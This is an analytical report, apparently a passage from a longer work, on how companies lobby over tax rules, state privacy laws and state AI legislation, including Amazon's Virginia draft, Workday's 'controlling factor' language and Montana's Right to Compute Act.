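These answers work less well for lobbying, since few people hire a tax lobbyist for enjoyment. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 1997–98 as their committees gave to candidates. Yet only 31% of companies in the sample used by *Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying* lobbied, and those that did spent about $1 million on average.

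Diminishing returns probably explain part of why companies don't spend more on lobbying when the average return is so high. Suppose a tax break is worth $100 million to a company. Its first $1 million of lobbying gets it a hearing and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, which is worth $30 million. The second $1 million raises the chance by only one point, which is worth $1 million. The average return is over 15 to 1, but the company has no reason to spend a third million. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* found a pattern like this among universities seeking money that Congress sets aside for named recipients. For universities that lobbied and had a representative on an appropriations committee, the evidence was consistent with spending up to the point where another dollar brought in about a dollar. Most universities with such a representative did not lobby,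 though, which leaves part of the low spending unexplained.

Lobbying may also cost companies more than what they pay lobbyists. *Follow the Money* found that investors earn an extra 6% to 8% a year on the shares of companies that lobby heavily, apparently as compensation for the risk that political fortunes will change. This raises the companies' cost of capital, and a model that includes this cost can reproduce the small sums that companies spend on lobbying. Free riding also helps explain the low spending, since a company can use a general tax break that its competitors paid to win.

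### After the law has passed

Companies keep lobbying after the president signs a tax bill, because the Treasury still has to write the detailed rules. The 2017 tax law created a minimum tax for large companies that reduce their American profits through payments, such as interest, to affiliates abroad. Foreign banks objected that US regulators required their American subsidiaries to borrow from the parent company, so that the parent would absorb losses in a crisis. They wanted the Treasury to exempt the interest on this debt.

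Congress had not written such an exemption. The Treasury proposed one in 2018 and, after banks commented, widened it in 2019 to cover some similar debt that foreign regulators required. The banks had a reasonable argument, since a company that borrows because a regulator tells it to is not obviously dodging tax. But if the statute defines the public interest, as Carpenter suggests, an exemption that Congress left out needs a better justification than the industry's request.

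### Keeping the government out of the market

A company can also profit from a promise that the government won't compete with it. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed with a group of tax-software companies that they would let many taxpayers file online for free, through a programme called Free File, and that the IRS would not offer a competing service. The companies benefited because every taxpayer who could not file directly with the government remained a possible customer.

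In April 2019 the House passed an industry-backed bill that would have required the IRS to keep running Free File under its existing agreements, which the IRS could otherwise have let lapse. Journalists then drew attention to the provision and reported that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had hidden its free version from search engines. Congress removed the provision before passing the bill that June, and in December the IRS and the companies dropped the IRS's promise not to compete with them. Publicity had more effect here than it had on Citigroup's provision, perhaps because Congress could remove this one without risking a government shutdown.

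The IRS launched its own free service, Direct File, in 2024, and the Trump administration ended it after the 2025 filing season. *Reviving Direct File* (Smith and Zucker, 2026), an article by two supporters of the service, reports that the administration's only rationale was a Treasury report that described Direct File as a duplicate of Free File. If so, Free File helped to keep the government out of the market even after the promise had ended. The companies' influence on the decision is less clear, since Smith and Zucker also blame people who oppose government services on principle.

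Free File's guided software still has an income limit, which was $89,000 in 2026, according to Hooray News' *IRS Free File Has an $89,000 Income Cap* (2026). Commercial companies may offer free filing more widely. Bramwell (2026), in *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*, reports that Intuit is relaunching a service that files federal returns of any complexity for free and charges $15 for state returns. Such offers support the argument that taxpayers do not need a public service, although a company can withdraw them at any time. Burnett (2026), in *The IRS Should Get to Compete with Private Tax Preparation Services Again*, wants the government to offer tax filing again. The code for the IRS's own service is public in its *Direct File* repository, so a later administration could build on it.

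## How did technology companies shape the state privacy laws?

In 2021 Virginia became the second US state, after California, to pass a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data in most industries instead of only a few such as banking or medicine. An Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Technology companies then urged other states to copy Virginia's law, and most states that have since passed privacy laws used some version of it.

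### How Amazon's draft became law in Virginia

Amazon failed to stop California's 2018 law, which lets people see the data a company holds on them. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) quotes a 2018 internal update in which Amazon's policy staff wrote, "We strongly prefer no regulation." The staff added that they would try to narrow any law that became inevitable. A former employee told Reuters that Amazon later put less effort into defeating bills and more into drafting its own for friendly legislatures.

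Virginia's legislature was friendly to Amazon. The company had chosen the state for its second headquarters, and its political donations there had grown from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. David Marsden, a Democratic state senator, had already helped pass an Amazon-drafted bill on delivery robots. He told Reuters that Amazon was "surprised how easy that went". Meade Spotts, a contract lobbyist for Amazon, then gave him the text of a privacy bill, and Marsden introduced it in January 2021.

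Amazon also referred Marsden to Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank Amazon described to him as a "neutral resource". Amazon had long funded the forum and had told Marsden so. At a committee hearing, he introduced Gray as an expert "not advocating for any position or any industry". According to *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the advocacy group Issue One, he mentioned "some corporate funding" but not Amazon's. Gray told Reuters that the forum was independent and had more than 200 donors. Feathers and Ng, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, found that technology companies made up more than 75% of its donors, but the forum said large technology companies supplied only a "small percentage" of its funding.

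The bill passed in February, within weeks of its introduction and with little opposition. Leonard Bennett, a Virginia attorney who advises the National Consumer Law Center, said consumer advocates had learned of it only shortly before it passed. Marsden told Feathers and Ng that privacy groups had been "asleep at the switch". He acknowledged that the people most affected by the law had written it, but said "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything".

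Amazon's willingness to supply a finished draft when nobody else had one probably mattered more than its donations. The donations don't show that Amazon bought the law, since it gave to both parties and even sent two unsolicited donations of $1,000 to Ibraheem Samirah. Samirah, who declined the money, was one of the few legislators who opposed the bill.

### What Virginia's choices mean for a person whose data is sold

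Virginia's law gives people new rights to ask to see, correct or delete their data and to opt out of its sale. For example, a woman can tell a shopping app to stop selling her purchase history to a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and resells it. The table compares Virginia's choices with stricter ones that other states have made, as described in The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* and *The Tech Industry Playbook*, a briefing from the civil rights group Color of Change.

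| Virginia's choice | What it means for her | A stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| People must opt out of sales | The app can sell her history until she finds out and objects, and she must repeat this with every other company | California makes companies honour a single browser setting that opts her out everywhere |
| A company may collect data for any purpose it discloses | The app can gather data it doesn't need if its privacy policy mentions this | Maryland limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product she asked for |
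| No private right of action, meaning no right for individuals to sue | If the app ignores her objection, she can't take it to court | California lets people sue, but only over data breaches |
| Only the attorney general enforces the law | She can complain, but a busy state office decides whether to act | California has a separate privacy agency |

Companies need a consumer's consent in advance only for sensitive data, which the law defines narrowly. Reuters reported that the law also lets companies collect and analyse smart-speaker recordings without consent. This exemption is especially valuable to Amazon, which makes the Alexa voice assistant.

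### Microsoft's bill in Washington

The template for the state privacy laws predates Virginia's law. In January 2019, legislators in Washington, the home state of Amazon and Microsoft, introduced the Washington Privacy Act, which borrowed from the European Union's privacy regulation. Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) argued that states had an important role because Congress had stalled.

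Microsoft publicly supported the bill. Its president, Brad Smith, also phoned legislators, and Ryan Harkins, a senior policy director, annotated the final draft and crossed out sections he found unsatisfactory, according to Zeng and colleagues. The attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out. Biometric Update's *Advocacy groups slam closed-door negotiations with big tech* reports that legislators invited Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a state business association to private talks on the text. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected, and the bill died that April.

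Legislators kept reintroducing the Washington bill, and it inspired Virginia's law. In March 2021 the Washington Senate passed a version 48–1, with support from Microsoft and Amazon. A House committee chair then added a limited right for consumers to sue. GeekWire's *Industry-backed digital privacy bill sees head-spinning changes* reports that technology lobbyists turned against the bill en masse. A Microsoft representative had testified a month earlier that it could become "the strongest privacy law in the United States", but did not appear among its supporters at the next hearing. The bill failed again. The companies were willing to accept new consumer rights as long as consumers could not enforce them in court.

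### How the template spread

Utah's law, like Virginia's, began with a draft its sponsor did not write. In late 2019, a lawyer for technology companies in California phoned Kirk Cullimore, a Utah state senator, and suggested that the state pass a business-friendly privacy law before it faced pressure for a stricter one. The lawyer sent some language for the law, and Cullimore told Feathers and Ng, "I introduced the bill as that." During the 2021 and 2022 sessions, five large technology companies had 23 lobbyists in the state, 13 of whom had never registered there before. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that called for stronger protections at the public hearings.

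Anton van Seventer, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, helped Cullimore present a revised text in 2022, and it became law that March. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as Target and General Motors. Politico (2024) found that the coalition had lobbied in at least 32 states. Its outside counsel, Andrew Kingman, had worked in at least 22 of them to block tougher rules or support business-friendly ones.

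In Connecticut the industry first had to defeat a stronger bill. In 2020 Bob Duff, the state Senate majority leader, proposed a bill that included a private right of action. He recalled a hearing room full of "every single lobbyist I've ever known in Hartford". The bill failed, as did another version in 2021. Another senator, James Maroney, took up a bill based on Virginia's. He told The Markup that the legislature's drafting office "took the Virginia language and applied Connecticut terminology". The law that passed in 2022 was a compromise that Maroney worked out partly with Kingman. Consumer Reports supported it only to prevent a weaker one.

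A company that can't supply the first draft can still change a bill through amendments that sound technical. Redefining one word may be enough. If "sale" covers only exchanges for money, a company can trade its customers' data for another company's services without legally selling it. The best-documented case is an earlier Washington law, from 2017, on biometric data such as fingerprints and voice recordings. Emails obtained by Reuters show that legislators inserted replacement language from lobbyists for Amazon and other companies, often verbatim. The sponsor praised the law as the first of its kind in the country, while Amazon's policy staff wrote that it would have "little, if any" direct impact on the company's practices.

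Companies also speak through other organisations. When Alaska considered a privacy bill, Microsoft submitted comments, as did the Software Alliance, a trade group Microsoft had founded, and four advertising groups to which it belonged. Legislators may have thought these were six separate opinions. At a 2021 hearing in Minnesota, the two invited experts were Gray and Jim Halpert, a former general counsel of the State Privacy and Security Coalition whom the agenda listed only as a lawyer at DLA Piper. Trade groups don't simply repeat each member's views, and Google told Feathers and Ng that funding a group did not mean endorsing its whole agenda. But legislators need to know who pays a witness before they can judge how much weight to give the testimony.

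### Montana and Maine

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, failed to pass a strong privacy bill in 2019 and tried again in 2023 with a bill based on Connecticut's law, which is more protective than Utah's. According to Zeng and colleagues, Kingman praised the draft in public but privately urged him to abandon the Connecticut model, then supported the same model in Maryland a few months later. Lobbyists sent Zolnikov "technical" changes by email and phone, often at the last minute. He objected to the idea that Montanans deserved less protection than people in other states, and resisted the most aggressive changes.

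Montana has a part-time legislature with few staff, and such legislatures usually copy the most legislation. Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, knew the subject and had compared other states' laws, which seems to have made up for much of this disadvantage. But Kingman had helped shape the Connecticut law that Zolnikov was defending, so Montana still followed the template, though it avoided a weaker version.

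Maine's legislature considered two privacy bills in 2024. Maggie O'Neil's would have limited the data companies could collect and let people sue them. Lisa Keim's followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter had worked on its first draft. Retailers, banks, insurers and car dealers opposed O'Neil's bill. It generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Neither bill passed. Zeng and colleagues credit Maine's lawmakers with not being misled by the industry's campaign, but companies also avoided new limits on what they could collect.

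In both states, a committed sponsor had an alternative text ready, which nobody had in Virginia. That wasn't enough in Oklahoma, where in 2021 Collin Walke, a Democrat, and the Republican House majority leader proposed a bill to require consent before any sale of data and let consumers sue. Walke told The Markup that AT&T's lobbyists persuaded House leaders to delay the hearing. He later accepted a "Virginia-esque" version to try to get the bill through the Senate, but it died there without a hearing.

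### How many of these laws did the industry write?

In a briefing hosted on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, Color of Change counts 17 states with "industry-drafted" laws but does not explain the count. States had passed 19 comprehensive privacy laws by then, so Color of Change probably counted all of them except California's and Maryland's, which it calls "citizen-centric". The 17 would then include Montana's law, which the same briefing lists as a success.

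The Markup applied a clearer test to proposals in 20 states in 2021. It classified 14 as based on Virginia's framework or weaker, because they either made people opt out of tracking and gave them no right to sue, or did not address these questions. The test compares what bills do, so it can't show who wrote them. Sponsors in Illinois and Kentucky said they had not consulted the industry, and that they and their staff had looked at other states' bills and settled on something similar.

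Feathers and Ng identify only four states where technology companies supplied draft language that led to a bill: Minnesota, Utah, Virginia and Washington. There may be others, since many states don't make lobbyists disclose which bills they worked on. But the 17 is better understood as a count of states whose laws resemble a model the industry favours. After Virginia passed its law, companies could influence other states without drafting anything, because legislators there would copy Virginia's text themselves.

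Much of the evidence comes from reporters and from groups that campaign for stronger laws. The Virginia account is the most reliable because Marsden, who had no obvious reason to invent it, confirmed that Amazon wrote the draft. Amazon disputed the premise of Reuters' investigation and said the reporting relied partly on early, incomplete documents, but did not comment on the drafting. None of these accounts includes a line-by-line comparison of Amazon's draft with the final law, like the one The New York Times made for Citigroup's draft, so it is unclear how much of the wording survived.

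### The case for a common template

Companies that operate nationally have a good argument for uniform rules. Take a retailer with 1,000 employees and $200 million in revenue that records the shopping habits of 30,000 people in each of the four states that passed privacy laws in 2026. The data isn't sensitive, and the retailer sells none of it. Under the thresholds in Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the retailer would have to comply in Alabama, where the law covers companies with data on more than 25,000 people, and in Louisiana, where revenue above $25 million is enough. It would not have to comply in Oklahoma, where the threshold is 100,000 people, or in Vermont, where it is 35,000. Working out which laws apply costs money, and a smaller company has fewer sales to spread that cost over.

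The industry also has reasons to oppose private lawsuits. TechNet, a trade group, said the cost of litigation over "good faith mistakes" could ruin businesses of any size. Amazon thinks state officials should handle complaints. Marsden's point that consumers "had nothing" before his bill deserves some weight. The right to see one's data is useful, although Color of Change calls the industry-approved laws worse than nothing because they create an illusion of privacy. After California's law passed, Amazon extended that right to customers nationwide, and a Reuters reporter used it to discover that the company had more than 90,000 recordings of her family.

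The argument for uniformity doesn't determine how strict the rule should be, though, because a national version of Maryland's law would also spare companies the cost of tracking different state rules. Uniformity was evidently not the first priority of lobbyists who urged Montana to depart from Connecticut's model while supporting that model in Maryland.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, action and a shift in policy. The industry's intent and action are well documented. The shift in policy is clearest in Connecticut, where a bill that let people sue was replaced by one that did not. Virginia had no stronger bill to displace, and we don't know whether one would have come later. If these laws are capture, they look like weak capture, because people are probably better off with them than with no law. That could change if Congress turned the template into a national law that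 barred states from passing stronger ones.

### Four new laws and a bill in Congress

No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Zeng and colleagues see the failure of industry-written bills that year as a sign that legislators were pushing back, but the stricter bills failed too. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed laws in 2026, bringing the total to 24 by the count of the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), although some lists have one fewer.

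Morgan Lewis describes the four new laws as largely Virginia-style. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and a company gets between 30 and 60 days to correct a violation before the state can act, although this grace period will expire in Louisiana and Vermont. Vermont's law is stricter than the others in several ways, including a ban on using location technology to track people near healthcare facilities. Virginia has also gone beyond its own template, moving in spring 2026 to ban the sale of precise location data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026).

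The larger debate is now in Congress, where House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. The bill would let people opt out of data sales and targeted advertising, and would require consent for the use of sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. It would also pre-empt state laws related to its provisions. Democrats objected that Maryland would lose its ban on selling sensitive data and that Californians would lose the ability to have every data broker delete their information with one request, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). In some ways the bill goes further than most state laws. For example, it would create a national registry of data brokers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in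 the State Privacy Landscape*.

Supporters of the bill cite the state laws as evidence of agreement. *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act’s Merits and Political Appeal* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a "bipartisan, multistate consensus" on which the bill draws. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*, the bill's drafters point out that the state "consensus framework", like the bill, has no private right of action. Legislators of both parties voted for those state laws, but technology companies had spent years lobbying against the right to sue, so its absence is poor evidence that legislators independently decided against it.

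The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April, and one of its subcommittees held a hearing in June. The bill is still pending in the committee, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026).

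## Who is writing the state bills on AI?

Some of the people who spread the privacy template also worked on the first state bills on AI. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who adapted Virginia's privacy law, convened legislators from several states to align their AI bills. In March 2024 an executive from Workday presented the company's proposals to this group. Workday makes software that employers use to manage staff and screen job applicants, and more than half of the Fortune 500 use it.

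Workday had also written a model bill. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential draft of it with bills introduced that January and February. The news site found closely similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

### One phrase in six states

One line of Workday's draft appeared in all six states with only slight changes. It limits the law to automated decision tools developed and marketed, or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire or fire.

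Suppose 500 people apply for a job. A tool scores them all, and a recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring applications and picks one. The other 480 people are rejected on their scores alone. But if the maker sells the tool as an aid to recruiters, the employer can argue that the recruiter made the decision and that the law doesn't apply. Coverage depends on how the maker designed and sold the tool, not on how much weight the employer gives the score. A law covering any tool that is a "substantial factor" in a decision would probably cover this one.

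Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the phrase "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, said an employer that claims the exemption would not even have to tell workers it uses the tool. No independent party would check the claim, because the bills rely on impact assessments that companies can do themselves. Like the privacy template, Workday's model bill gives individuals no right to sue.

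Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI and remains accountable. The distinction is reasonable, but a recruiter who never opens 480 applications is not informed about them. The bills also let the company decide which kind of decision it is making. Workday had a direct interest in the distinction because Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had sued it after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday says the lawsuit has no merit.

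The evidence that Workday supplied the text is stronger in some states than in others. Maroney said that Workday had sent him its model and that he had considered its ideas. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had collaborated on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her bill quoted a Workday lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed to its development", and a Microsoft executive also offered support. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is right, legislators may have brought the wording there themselves, as they did with Virginia's privacy law.

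Narrow wording alone doesn't reveal an industry author, though. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that stops employers from relying "solely" on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. The state's labour federation welcomed it. "Solely" sounds narrower than "controlling factor", because a small human contribution might be enough to avoid the ban. But "solely" limits only that ban, whereas Workday's phrase limited everything in the bill, including the duty to tell workers about the tool.

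### Counting copies of three model bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, measured how far Workday's text had spread. The team searched 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, for text from three model bills: Workday's, an ALEC model that creates an advisory AI office in state government, and the Online Civil Rights Act, written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

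They split the texts into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. They then scored each pair of sentences for similarity, based on how much text would have to be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or more.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
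| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Those 25 matches are about 1.4% of the bills. Most AI bills covered subjects that the Workday and Lawyers' Committee models don't emphasise, such as deepfakes and task forces. The study's category closest to those two models, consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, contains 319 bills. Even if all 21 matches with the two models fell in that category, they would be only about one in 15 of its bills. The counts are also for bills introduced, and most bills never become law.

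Legislators used the civil rights group's text at least as often as Workday's. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, for example, follows it almost sentence by sentence but leaves out a section on data security. Five of the civil rights text's 12 matches were in Congress, while all of Workday's were in the states. The ACLU was not neutral, since it had endorsed the federal bill and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's model. But the researchers applied the same threshold to all three models.

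Workday's matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may partly explain the decline. That seems plausible, but with numbers this small, a few sponsors changing their plans for unrelated reasons would produce the same result.

The threshold also misses some influence. Connecticut's bill fell below it, although Maroney acknowledged receiving Workday's model and The Record found key language that matched almost word for word. The researchers compared only the latest version of each bill, so they would have missed text that legislators had already removed. For bills of more than 5,000 words, they compared only the passages around their AI keywords. A bill could also borrow the "controlling factor" sentence, which largely determines which tools Workday's model covers, and still fall far short of ten matches.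 If a legislator changed "controlling" to "substantial", the law would cover many more tools, but the sentence would probably still count as a match.

A bigger problem is that some of the matching bills may have come before the models. Nobody outside Workday and the legislatures knows when the company began sharing its draft, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the three matching bills from 2023 may have influenced it. The Lawyers' Committee did not release its model until December 2023, so most of its four matches from that year probably came before the model. Without the 2023 bills, the Lawyers' Committee has eight matches, Workday has six and ALEC has four.

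Even ALEC's four are uncertain, since one was in Utah, which had already set up an AI office and a "learning laboratory" before ALEC finalised a model for both in August 2024. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), ALEC's guide for legislators, presents Utah's law as the example to follow.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The order of events is clearer in Montana. Daniel Zolnikov, the state senator who had resisted lobbyists' changes to his privacy bill, introduced the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) in January 2025. Under the Act, government may restrict the lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts use a similar test for laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech. The Act's broad definition of computational resources includes hardware, software,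 algorithms and networks. A later legislature could override the Act by statute, so it constrains cities, counties and state agencies the most.

The bill originally contained a strong safety requirement as well. If an AI system controlled any part of a critical infrastructure facility, the company or other organisation using it had to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The version that the Montana Legislature enacted has no such requirement:

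| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered by the infrastructure rule | Any that control a critical facility | Only "critical" AI |
| Ability to shut the AI system off | Required | Not required |
| Planning | A fallback plan, reviewed and tested every year | A "reasonable" risk management policy, written after deployment |
| What can justify a restriction on computing | A compelling interest in public health or safety | Any compelling interest in protecting the public |
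| Fees on computing | Count as a restriction | No longer listed |

A water company might comply with the Act by having a written policy, even if its staff had never practised running the plant without AI. It might not need a policy at all, because the Act defines "critical" AI as a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but never defines that phrase. In other AI bills, the phrase refers to decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and insurance. It is unclear whether it includes opening a valve.

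The last two changes in the table made it easier for government to regulate or charge for computing, so the revision was not entirely a victory for industry.

Zolnikov requested the amendment that removed the shutdown requirement. The Montana Legislature's copy lists him as the requester and Jason Mohr as the drafter, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the legislature suggested the change. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the safety rule changed in favour of the companies that run AI systems, but evidence that they caused the change is missing.

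*2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) reports that a Senate committee approved the amended bill in February. The full Senate passed it 50–0, the House passed it 61–38 with only three Democrats in favour, and the governor signed it on April 16. The following January, the tracker still listed the law under a title that mentioned "requiring shutdowns", so anyone who read only the title would have thought the requirement had survived.

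### Did Montana copy ALEC?

Montana's law closely resembles ALEC's model Right to Compute Act. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* called the two nearly identical but didn't say which came first. Given ALEC's history, a reader could easily assume that Montana copied the model.

ALEC's model came after Montana's law. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) reports that ALEC's task forces approved the model at a meeting in Indianapolis in July 2025. Montana's governor had signed the law three months earlier. Morabito writes that the law "helped inspire" the model, and ALEC would have little reason to give away credit it could have claimed. The content fits this order too. Morabito's description of the model includes risk management policies at critical facilities but doesn't mention shutting AI systems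 off, so the model resembles the law Montana enacted more than the bill Zolnikov introduced.

An outside group may still have shaped the text of Montana's Act before ALEC adopted its version. Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes right-to-compute laws, credit Tanner Avery and the Frontier Institute with getting the law enacted, but they do not say whether the Frontier Institute drafted any of it. As with "stand your ground", ALEC's model followed a state's law, so an analyst who assumed from the matching text that the model came first would name the wrong source.

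ALEC's version then became a template for other states, without the shutdown requirement. Americans for Prosperity recommends it in its January 2026 guide, the *AI Policy Reform Playbook*, and the State Policy Network published Barkley and Chinault's article. Hertel-Fernandez had described these two organisations and ALEC as parts of one network, and all three were now promoting the same idea.

They had won few laws with it by mid-2026. In April, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) urged New Hampshire to become the second state, after Montana, to pass one. The House had approved the bill unanimously. But after a Senate vote in May, the bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Idaho bill failed in committee. In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill in June,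 according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. Like Montana's law, the Ohio bill would require a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

At a public hearing on New Hampshire's bill, its sponsor, Keith Ammon, had an AI tool give spoken testimony to the committee. Barkley and Chinault think this may have been the first time this happened in the United States.

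### ALEC's other AI models

The Right to Compute Act is one of seven model policies in ALEC's 2026 toolkit. Legislators, companies and policy experts developed the policies in ALEC's task force on communications and technology. Two of them extend existing criminal laws to sexual deepfakes and are hard to describe as favours to industry. Most of the others would limit new regulation of AI or encourage states to rely on the laws they already have.

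One of these, the Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act, appears in the toolkit under the heading of protecting children and consumers. It confirms that illegal discrimination is still illegal when done with AI. But according to ALEC's summary, it also avoids imposing "vicarious liability", meaning responsibility for someone else's conduct, on developers who neither intend nor knowingly facilitate discrimination.

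Under such a law, if an employer bought a screening tool that turned out to reject older people, an applicant could still sue the employer, but the tool's maker might escape liability by showing that it didn't know. A maker that is liable only for what it knows has less reason to test its product for bias, though it is fair not to hold it liable for every misuse. Companies that face claims like Mobley's would benefit from the law, but that doesn't show that any of them wrote it.

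Taxpayers Protection Alliance's toolkit *Taxing Bias* (2025) says that the alliance drafted another model bill, the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, which ALEC's public and private members then voted to adopt. The bill would bar states from singling out AI for special taxes, such as a tax on the computing power used to train AI systems. As an example of the taxes the alliance opposes, the toolkit cites a 2023 New York bill that would have put a surcharge on companies that replace workers with machines or software.

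In 2026 ALEC announced 74 more model policies on many subjects, including AI and data centres. But legislators have many other texts to choose from. By Morabito's count, states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 118.

### The laws on the largest AI models

Workday makes AI tools for employers, not the largest general-purpose models. States have also begun to regulate the companies that build those models. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law on models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take massive computing power to train (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It sets reporting standards for the risk of someone using a model to cause large-scale harm, for example by building a biological weapon.

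Illinois modelled its law on the laws California and New York adopted in late 2025. Showing whether an AI developer supplied any of the wording would take the kind of evidence that exists for Citigroup and Workday, such as a leaked draft or a sponsor's account of where the text came from.

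## Do AI companies want weak rules, or rules that keep out rivals?

Critics accuse AI companies of two nearly opposite kinds of regulatory capture. One accusation is that the companies block or weaken safety rules, which would be corrosive capture. The other is that the leading developers promote safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, which is closer to what Stigler described. Both could be true, since AI companies disagree with one another about regulation.

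### Who makes each accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation that an AI company wants rules that keep out rivals. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported a California law, SB 53, that spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

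Amodei's point about SB 53 is the better of his two arguments. Anthropic could gain from a rule that hurt only the start-ups that train their own models, because those compete with it, while start-ups that build apps on its model are its customers.

Some safety rules could also be hard on open-weight developers, which publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run it. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight developer couldn't.

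In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue that companies want weak rules. They describe companies and governments working together to weaken oversight in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and want policymakers to treat this as an emergency.

The people making these accusations often have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' warnings about capture are sincere, including those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's two founders have since given $50 million to a political network that wants light regulation. Anthropic backs a rival network that criticises the industry's efforts against regulation.

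### What evidence would tell them apart?

Suppose a safety law costs any developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. If the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million, no covered company would pay more than 0.4% of its revenue. A company that wanted the law to keep out rivals should therefore oppose the exemption. One that wanted weak rules would instead ask for lower fines, fewer audits or later enforcement for itself.

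Support for a strict rule is harder to interpret. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices. But a company that profits from a rule may also sincerely believe it is necessary.

The best evidence would come from comparing the changes companies request in private with the final text. Public statements are a poor substitute. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private.

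### What experts and newspapers have noticed

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, research and advocacy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider, for example by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race. Experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and industry influence over academic research in 10.

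Most interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak regulation or none. Experts discussed using regulation against competitors in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products. That reason is out of date, now that Illinois has a law for models that bring in more than $500 million a year. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This is a good argument about companies that train the largest models, but it applies less to those that adapt an open-weight model someone else paid to train.

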